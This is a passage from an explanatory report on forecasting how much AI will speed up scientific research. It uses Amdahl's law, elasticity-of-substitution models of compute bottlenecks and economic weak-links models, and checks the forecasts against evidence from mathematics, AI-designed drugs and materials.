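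The law assumes that the stages follow one another and that the amount of work in each stays the same. If the team did ten weeks of its desk work while experiments were running, the project originally took only 90 weeks. Making the desk work instant then saves 30 weeks, a speed-up of 1.5. An estimator should therefore count only the weeks in which a stage was holding up the project.

The law also does not predict output, the number of projects finished in a given time. A laboratory that can run experiments for only 12 projects a year cannot finish more than 12 a year, however many it plans, although each may finish sooner. A forecast has to specify whether it concerns the time to finish one project or the number finished each year.

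### Multiplying the stages

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, whose model of prioritised search appeared earlier, multiply the stages instead of adding them. In a 2026 book chapter, also called *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues write the productivity of research as a product of four terms:

**productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests**

The term for questions is the chance that a team comes up with a research question in a given period. The term for ideas measures how readily the team finds a promising combination of existing ideas. The term for designs is the chance that a test succeeds, and the term for tests is the number of tests a scientist can perform in a given time. Multiplying the productivity by the existing stock of knowledge and the number of scientists gives the rate at which new knowledge appears.

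Doubling any one of the four terms doubles the output, and doubling all four multiplies it by 16. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, doubling the speed of one of four equally long stages makes a project only 1.14 times as fast. The product has no built-in ceiling, but some of its terms are probabilities, which cannot exceed one. If 5% of tests succeed today, better designs can raise output at most 20-fold.

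Gains in the number of tests and in their success rate can be multiplied because both describe the same stage. A laboratory that runs 20 tests a week with a 5% success rate averages one success a week. If the success rate doubles, it averages two, and if it also runs twice as many tests, it averages four. Multiplying would be wrong for the lengths of separate stages. If the team spends eight weeks planning before any test begins, faster testing does not shorten those eight weeks.

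Most estimates need both multiplication, to find how long a stage takes, and addition, to find the total. If a better predictor triples the success rate in the 100-week project, the team needs five rounds of experiments instead of 15. The experiments then take 15 weeks instead of 45, and the project takes 70 weeks instead of 100. The threefold improvement in one term makes the project 1.43 times as fast.

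Agrawal and colleagues assume that, for about ten years, human judgment will remain hard for AI to match across the full range of scientific work. They also cite Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity had fallen in a range of fields. If that decline continues, some of the gain from AI will only offset it, and a forecast that multiplies last decade's pace by the expected speed-up will be too high.

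### Replacing one input with another

Neither method allows for trade-offs between inputs. A team that is short of laboratory time can analyse its existing data more thoroughly, and a team that is short of analysts can run a few more experiments. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. They often assume that it stays constant and write

**Y = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r)**

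Here Y is the pace of research, K is the supply of experiments (or of the computing to run them) and L is the supply of cognitive labour, from people or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight a shows how much K matters, and the elasticity e equals 1 / (1 − r).

When e is below 1, r is negative, so the term with L shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If K stays fixed, the pace can then never exceed

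**ceiling = (1 / a)^(e / (1 − e))**

With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the ceiling is 2, so even unlimited reasoning would only double the pace. With an elasticity of about 0.83, the exponent is 5 and the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32. The table shows how quickly the pace approaches the ceiling.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
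| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

Amdahl's law is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5, so anyone who uses it implicitly assumes that value. The equation then simplifies to Y = 1 / [a / K + (1 − a) / L], which adds up the time each part takes. In the 100-week project the fixed share is 0.6, so the maximum speedup is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. An elasticity of zero describes the laboratory that can finish only 12 projects a year however many it plans. Values above 0.5 describe teams that can change their methods to use more of whichever input has become cheaper.

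The weight a matters as much as the elasticity. If the team divides its budget efficiently, a equals the fixed input's share of current costs. At an elasticity of 0.83, raising a from one half to three quarters cuts the ceiling from 32 to about 4. Equal weights probably overstate the ceiling for AI research, where experiments take much of the money.

### Data from four AI companies

Few people have tried to measure the elasticity for research itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes.

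On this simple comparison, the elasticity was 2.58. This means that if the price of computing halves relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much computing per employee, so its computing bill per employee triples. With any elasticity above 1, limited computing would set no ceiling on the pace of research.

Whitfill and Wu then measured computing by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the company's largest models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

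The estimates lead to opposite conclusions because models grew faster than computing became cheaper. Suppose the same company's largest model now needs 12 times as much computing to train. Six times as much computing per employee is then enough for only half as many full-size experiments, each costing six times as much as before. The company has tripled its spending per employee on these experiments despite the higher price, which suggests that it could not easily do without them. If we count large experiments, the company's purchases look like dependence on an expensive input, even though they look like a switch to a cheap one if we count computing.

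Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took only a minority of research and development computing. It also makes the number of full-size experiments constant, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could make their second estimate badly wrong.

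The first estimate uses better data, but it changed enormously when the size of companies' models was taken into account, which should not have happened if it described the companies' choices correctly. Until someone obtains better data, a careful forecast for AI research should include elasticities both well below and above 1.

### Whether limits on computing bind early or late

The elasticity matters most to people who expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. Critics at Epoch AI pointed to an estimated elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. With equal weights, that would limit AI research to about six times today's pace. Tom Davidson responds in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the organisation describes as a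 rough research note.

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of the elasticity in other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, with ceilings from roughly 2 to 100. He argues that the elasticity in AI research is probably higher, between 0.83 and 1.

- The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only a factor of about two. AI could raise cognitive labour a thousandfold or more, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.
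- Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher because firms have time to reorganise production. Fast AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.
- The estimates cover extra workers but not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher.
- Better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same processors, so the supply of experiments isn't really fixed.
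- Researchers need only one productive route, such as drawing conclusions from small experiments or making better use of existing models. They can choose the one that depends least on computing.

The most specific objection is to the argument about better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu note that if the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments. They make each experiment more powerful, but the largest models improve in proportion. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell. That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, because at that value hiring more researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It doesn't rule out a value such as 0.5 or 0.7.

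Davidson also thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible, given how much researchers could do with unlimited reasoning. He bases this on his own judgment and on conversations with AI researchers. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

If Davidson is right about the range, a shortage of computing would make little difference at first. With ten times the labour, the pace rises 2.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2-fold at an elasticity of 1, and few real estimates are precise enough to distinguish the two. He expects a significant difference only once labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, the paces at the two elasticities already differ threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold, which matters a great deal for forecasting a date. And if computing has a weight of three quarters, a thousand times the labour raises the pace only 2.8-fold at an elasticity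 of 0.83.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines this as progress equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. The range is wide because no one knows much about the elasticity.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists use the same arithmetic to forecast growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which both production and research consist of many tasks, all essential. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

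Their warm-up exercises use the ceiling formula from above, with the unautomated part of the economy as the fixed share. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If AI supplied unlimited software, output would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. Cognitive labour, or work that can be done remotely on a computer, accounts for roughly a third of output. Unlimited cognitive labour would leave two thirds of the economy unautomated. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would then rise by 50%, since 1 / (2/3) is 1.5.

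The 50% depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. At 0.3 the formula gives 19%, and at 0.75 it gives almost 240%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a separate 19% from a published essay by Charles Jones, one of the two economists. That figure is for an economy where cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs, which implies an elasticity of about 0.2. Anyone quoting one of these numbers needs to include its share and elasticity.

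History gives some support for low elasticities. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Modern AI can help with those decisions, so the comparison may understate what it can do.

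Jones and Tonetti also simulate how the economy might change over time. Automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, so growth speeds up, but the remaining human tasks slow the process. In Jones's February 2026 slides, simulated income per person was 4% above its previous trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. The 40-year figure was 13% in the March version of the paper and 15% in Jones's May slides. Jones and Tonetti warn in the paper that their numbers are preliminary.

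Those figures are for the case in which AI continues the pattern of past automation, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti also try a gap of 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% a year by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The elasticity is 0.3 in both cases, so the difference in growth comes from how fast machines improve and take over more tasks.

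Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. Research may likewise gain more from automating a stage that people still do by hand than from improving one that AI already does well. The evidence is weaker than the precise figure suggests, because their measure of past automation, which they call "heroic", comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

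Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the model but not the slow pace of automation. It predicts that robots will match a typical human worker at general physical work by about 2030, after which people would no longer be the weak links. Growth would then reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case Jones has presented. Energy and other resources would still limit growth. That forecast would depend much more on when the robots arrive than on the elasticity.

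Disagreements like this one explain much of the spread in published forecasts. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) cites predictions that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI would improve. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to their views on weak links. A forecaster who tracks only how fast models are improving may therefore miss the larger source of uncertainty.

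### Can better reasoning shrink the fixed share?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the best-known argument against treating experiments as fixed. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years, roughly ten times the normal pace.

Amodei accepts that reasoning has limits. He suggests studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, quotes this passage at the start of a paper on AI and research. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Amodei on three limits in biology: data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of living things. But he argues that reasoning can find ways around such limits over time. Better instruments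 can measure more at once, and better experiments can answer a question in fewer attempts.

The 100-week project shows how much depends on whether AI does this or only speeds up the desk work.

| What AI changes | Desk work | Experiments | Waiting | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 weeks | 45 weeks | 15 weeks | 100 weeks | 1 |
| Desk work becomes instant | 0 | 45 | 15 | 60 | 1.7 |
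| Also, 5 rounds replace 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Also, each round takes one week | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 5 |

In the last two rows, better reasoning has reduced the share that Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Waiting time is now the limit, and even instant experiments would make the project at most 6.7 times as fast.

The same test applies to claims about AI and experiments. An AI system that writes a protocol in minutes instead of days shortens the desk work but does not reduce the fixed share. A system that lets a team skip a round, or replaces a three-week measurement with a one-week measurement, does reduce it. AlphaFold did so for many projects by removing the need to determine a protein's structure in the laboratory. Testing such a claim requires comparing the number and length of the rounds a project needs with and without the AI system, for problems of similar difficulty.

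Drug development is a harder test. For each drug to arrive ten times as fast, the 117 months before approval would have to shrink to less than a year, but the review alone takes 16 months. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Cutting trials from 70 months to 12 would reduce the total to 59 months, about half the current time. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this reasoning flawed because a lack of intelligence is rarely the most important barrier to progress today.

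But progress in medicine could become ten times as fast even if no single drug arrived ten times as quickly. If every molecule that entered non-clinical work reached the market, instead of 8.5%, the same number of starts would produce almost 12 times as many approved drugs. This is the most favourable version of Amodei's argument, because better reasoning might well reduce failures even where it can't shorten a trial.

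Recruiting patients would then become the bottleneck. For every 12 molecules that start today, fewer than two reach phase 3. If all 12 reached it, companies would need about seven times as many phase 3 trials, at roughly $90 million each, and volunteers for all of them. They might be able to run smaller trials if the drugs worked much better than today's, since a large effect is easier to detect. But unless trials or reviews became shorter, the first of these drugs would still reach patients almost ten years after work on them began.

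Amodei predicts that AI will keep getting smarter but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect, according to a footnote quoted in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of his essay. A commenter there doubts that anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to calling any stage permanently fixed, but it provides no number to use in an estimate, and a forecast should include unknown shortcuts only in its optimistic case.

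### Making the forecast

An estimator can put these pieces together in six steps.

1. Choose what to forecast: the finishing date of one project, or the number of successes a year.
2. List the stages and how long each has held up similar projects. Use dated records, such as orders and laboratory logs, because people remember waiting time poorly.
3. Estimate how much faster each stage will become, including the time people spend checking and repairing AI output.
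4. Decide whether more reasoning can replace experiments, and how many. If the stages are fixed, use Amdahl's law. If a team can change its methods, change the number of rounds directly or try several elasticities.
5. Give a cautious, a central and an optimistic value for each stage, then calculate the total for each case.
6. Work out the new share of each stage, and repeat the forecast when a tool, a price or a rule changes.

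The table applies the procedure to the 100-week project. The optimistic case assumes five rounds of two weeks each, and the central case assumes nine rounds of three weeks each.

| Stage | Now | Cautious | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 40 weeks | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Experiments | 45 weeks | 45 | 27 | 10 |
| Approvals and deliveries | 15 weeks | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 100 weeks | 80 | 52 | 24 |
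| Speed-up | 1 | 1.25 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The outer cases are more likely if the stages improve together. If each of the three stages independently had a 10% chance of reaching its optimistic value, all three would reach it in only one in a thousand projects. The real chance is higher because a better model would probably help with both the desk work and the choice of experiments, though it would do less to speed up deliveries.

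Desk work took 40% of the time at first but takes 19% in the central case. Making it instant would now save 10 weeks, while halving the time spent on experiments would save 13.5. Halving the wait for approvals and deliveries would save 7.5 weeks and may require only applying earlier.

For AI research and other work where labour and computing can partly replace each other, the estimator can try elasticities of 0.5, 0.71 and 0.83 and see whether the decision changes. With equal weights and ten times the labour, they give 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8 times the pace. A company deciding whether to double its stock of agents may not need to know which elasticity is right. With a thousand times the labour, the speed-up ranges from 2 to 10 times, and a plan that needs a tenfold speed-up works only if the elasticity is 0.83.

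A speed-up also takes time to affect a field's results, because projects already under way benefit only in their remaining stages. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* gives the example of cancer vaccines that people have credited to AI, although the first trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed and after years of laboratory work. If AI halved the 31-month non-clinical stage for every drug project that started today, the first approvals would arrive after about 102 months instead of 117, so the number of new drugs would barely change for more than eight years.

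## Checking forecasts against the record in each field

If the cost explanation is right, research should speed up first in fields with cheap, reliable evaluators, and later or less in fields that depend on slow physical tests. Testing this requires choosing an outcome to count in each field, knowing its usual rate before AI, and allowing enough time for results to appear.

Counting papers would hide differences in how much each field is speeding up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The number grew by 27% to 28% in both the physical sciences, which included mathematics, and the life sciences, so by that measure the two were speeding up equally. It would be better to count solved problems, approved drugs and materials in use.

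When a prediction was made also matters. DeBardeleben's account of scarcity cites OpenAI's October 2026 results, so those results cannot be an independent test of it. Results in fields that have not yet sped up will be better evidence.

### Famous problems in mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many people or AI systems had resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four, and the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 produced fewer than 32 altogether. The recent pace, 64 a year, is therefore at least 68 times the earlier average. The wave included the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

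An older estimate gives a similar figure. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that about half of those still open are resolved every 100 years. At that rate, about 0.35 out of every 100 open problems would be resolved in six months, so 32 is roughly 90 times the expected number.

Both comparisons probably overstate the speed-up in mathematics as a whole. Problems often become famous because people have failed to solve them, so people solve the problems on a list of famous ones unusually slowly. The number of mentions also measures fame rather than difficulty. But the jump is also large when problems are ranked by importance. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important.

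AI has solved more than just the problems that a counterexample can settle, which are often the quickest to check. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's release, they made up 21%.

The low cost of checking can't explain why the jump came in 2026, since proof checkers had existed for decades. That cost barely changed during the year, but a far larger share of attempts succeeded. We can therefore use the cost of checking to predict which fields will speed up first once models are good enough, but not when that will happen.

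The practical uses that follow from solving a problem are also worth counting. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas. If the outcome of interest is useful technology, mathematics has not yet passed the test either.

### Cheap tests outside mathematics

Weather forecasting is a physical science in which predictions are unusually easy to check. Forecasters can immediately compare a model with decades of past weather, and new observations arrive every day. Stanford HAI reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts already uses AI models operationally. The AI model FourCastNet 3 produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches. These products are in use, as the cost explanation would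 predict, but faster forecasts do not necessarily mean faster research on weather.

GPT-5 helped to develop a protein-making mixture that Ginkgo Bioworks now sells. This case also fits the forecast, because the laboratory tests were cheap and usually took less than a day. The relevant difference is the cost of the tests, not whether they are run on a computer or in a laboratory.

Some computational fields fit the forecasts less well. Stanford HAI cites tests in which leading models replicated fewer than 20% of astrophysics results at the scale of a whole paper and scored about 17% on real bioinformatics analyses, though neither task needs a new physical experiment. The scores date from 2025, and current models are much stronger, but the scores show that a field with cheap tests can still gain little while most attempts fail.

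### AI-designed drugs in trials

By October 2026 the FDA had not yet fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. If it is approved, its status as the first would be disputed, because Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) notes that FDA records don't show whether a company used AI to discover a drug, so any count depends on who labels drugs as AI-discovered.

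Trial results provide more evidence. In phase 1, companies mainly test whether a drug is safe and how the body handles it. In phase 2, they look for signs that it works. The best-known analysis, by Jayatunga and colleagues, covered 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind that analysis's success rates. The health-data company IQVIA (2026) later compared AI-enabled programmes at emerging drug companies with similar programmes that did not use AI. The usual rates in the third row come from *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*.

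| Group | Success in phase 1 | Success in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs, to 2023 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| AI-enabled programmes, latest three years | 75% | About the same as similar programmes |
| Usual rate, all drugs | 52% | 29% |
| FDA's general guide | About 70% | About 33% |

The samples are small, so 21 successes in 24 are compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 97%, and four successes in ten with a rate from 12% to 74%. The choice of comparison matters just as much, because IQVIA's 75% is far above the usual 52% but only slightly above the FDA's 70%. IQVIA's own comparison with similar programmes is the most informative, and it found a substantial advantage in phase 1 but none in phase 2. Too few of the drugs have completed phase 3 to calculate a rate.

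An advantage that appears only in phase 1 has two main explanations. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that AI has become good at designing well-behaved molecules, which is what phase 1 tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen biological target helps patients, and AI has not yet made the choice of target more reliable. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, are more sceptical, noting that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases with chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. In that case, much of the advantage comes from choosing easier projects.

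About 8.1% of drugs that enter phase 1 normally win approval. If the whole advantage is real and later success rates don't change, raising phase 1 success from 52% to 75% would increase that share to 11.7%, or 44% more approvals from the same number of trial entrants. That gain is valuable but tiny compared with the change in mathematics. Boston Consulting Group also found a positive but modest net effect using the earlier data, according to ProMarket, assuming that phase 3 success would stay at its historical rate.

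AI has saved more time before trials. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to refining the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This usually takes four to five years. Rentosertib entered phase 1 in 2021. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a later trial in which 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites tolerated the drug well, and their lung function improved more at higher doses. The company saved up to three and a half years at the start, but the drug still had no FDA approval five years after its first trial began. Rentosertib is a prominent success, so its 18 months should not be used as the average in an estimate.

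Other drug candidates have failed, including Verge Genomics's treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

Total drug approvals have not jumped. *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far* (Hume, 2026) counted 46 new drugs approved by mid-October, a pace of about 58 for the year, compared with the record of 59 set in 2018. Approvals per dollar would be a better measure of whether AI is reversing Eroom's law, but it also lags by years.

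### Materials in use

For materials, success should be counted in products that people buy because the material works. Crystals predicted by systems such as GNoME are candidates. Making one in a laboratory is progress, but the material must then perform well, last for years in use and be cheap enough to manufacture.

Most published measures cover only the stages before those steps. According to Stanford HAI's entry for MatterGen, the crystal generator mentioned earlier, its candidates have more than twice the novelty and stability of those from existing methods. A battery project by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory went further in 2024. The team used AI and simulations to cut 32 million candidates to 18, then made one and tested it in a working prototype battery that was not on sale.

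The lack of products so far is weak evidence against AI. When the US government launched its Materials Genome Initiative in 2011, it estimated that a new material usually took 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use. If AI halved that time, a project that began in 2023 would bring a material to market between 2028 and 2033.

One study seemed to provide the missing evidence much sooner. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described 1,018 scientists at an unnamed company that had supposedly given its teams, in random order, an AI tool for designing materials. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

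Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had praised the paper. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials asked them questions about it, and the two economists took the concerns to MIT. After a confidential review, the university announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not publish the details, citing student privacy law.

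Nobody should use the paper's numbers, including in estimates that took them from another source. The paper had looked like the only large randomised evidence that AI leads to more materials and products. It had also seemed to support the cost explanation, because the reported gain shrank from 44% for materials to 17% for prototypes. Without it, whether AI helps materials scientists is an open question again.

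### More papers on fewer topics

The career advantages mentioned earlier come from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, compared its classifications with those of experts, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

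Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point, with similar papers close together, and comparing how widely samples of papers spread. AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than other papers. Scientists also engaged 22% less with one another's work, judging by the links among papers that cited the same research.

The data can't show how much of the personal advantage AI caused, since productive scientists may be more likely to adopt it, but they do show why individual output is a poor test of a field's progress. If AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data, papers on those questions will multiply while harder questions receive less attention. This fits the cost explanation, because questions with plenty of data are cheaper to work on, but it also means that some of a field's apparent speed-up may come from scientists changing what they study.

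### Other explanations for the pattern

Training data could explain much of the same pattern. Stanford HAI finds that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with strong data infrastructure, including structural biology, chemistry and materials science. Protein structure is the hardest case for a simple cost explanation, because AlphaFold transformed the field years before the wave in mathematics, even though determining a structure in a laboratory is expensive. But the archive of known structures also let researchers test predictions cheaply, by hiding a known structure and comparing the prediction with it. The two explanations are difficult to separate where old measurements can both train a model and test it.

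Company priorities also affect how much AI produces in each field. Hall describes AI companies using proofs to showcase their models, and OpenAI chose mathematics for its October release. A similar effort in biology might have produced more than biology has so far. But many companies have worked on drug discovery. Jayatunga and colleagues examined more than 100 companies built around AI, and IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 count in which 117 AI-enabled treatments from 63 companies had entered human trials. Companies may also have chosen mathematics partly because its results are cheap to test, in which case their priorities are one way that costs affect the pace of research.

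Regulation clearly slows drugs, but it is a less convincing explanation for materials, most of which companies can test or sell without anything like an FDA review. It also does not explain why AI-enabled drugs do no better than others in phase 2. James Zou of Stanford University points Hall to a more practical obstacle, the limits of laboratory automation, which are tighter for animal work than for chemistry.

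The strongest alternative explanation for the lack of approved drugs is that the results are not in yet. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median clinical development time of 8.3 years and an approval rate of 7.9% for drugs entering phase 1. A typical drug approved at the end of 2026 would therefore have entered trials in 2018, and the 75 compounds that had entered trials by 2023 would eventually produce about six approvals, some of them in the 2030s. Having no approvals today is weak evidence about whether AI works.

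The cost explanation itself predicts a long delay, but a delay and a lasting limit on testing lead to different forecasts. If drugs are only late, approvals should eventually surge and stay high. If trials limit how many drugs companies can test, approvals will rise modestly however many good candidates are waiting. The growing backlogs of untested hypotheses in the survey described earlier fit the second possibility better, if the hypotheses are good.

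### What would count against the cost explanation

Several observations would be hard to reconcile with it:

- AI-discovered drugs succeed in 80% of, say, 100 phase 2 trials, and approvals multiply, while trials remain as slow and expensive as today. Better reasoning would then have made up for costly tests.
- Agents become good at computational astrophysics or bioinformatics, where many checks are cheap, but the number of confirmed findings hardly rises over several years.
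- Automated laboratories cut the cost and duration of a common materials test tenfold, and after allowing for the usual delay, no more materials reach the market.
- A field receives a large new dataset and speeds up as much as mathematics did, although new tests cost the same and the data cannot replace them. This would favour the training-data explanation.

The forecasts of AI company leaders can be tested in the same way. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) cites several, including the tenfold pace that Dario Amodei expects in biology and medicine. Measured in new drugs, that would mean about 580 approvals a year. The 2026 total does not refute his forecast, because the period it covers starts only once powerful AI exists. To make the forecast testable, he would have to specify which system marks the start of that period, which outcomes count and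 how many should appear by a given year.
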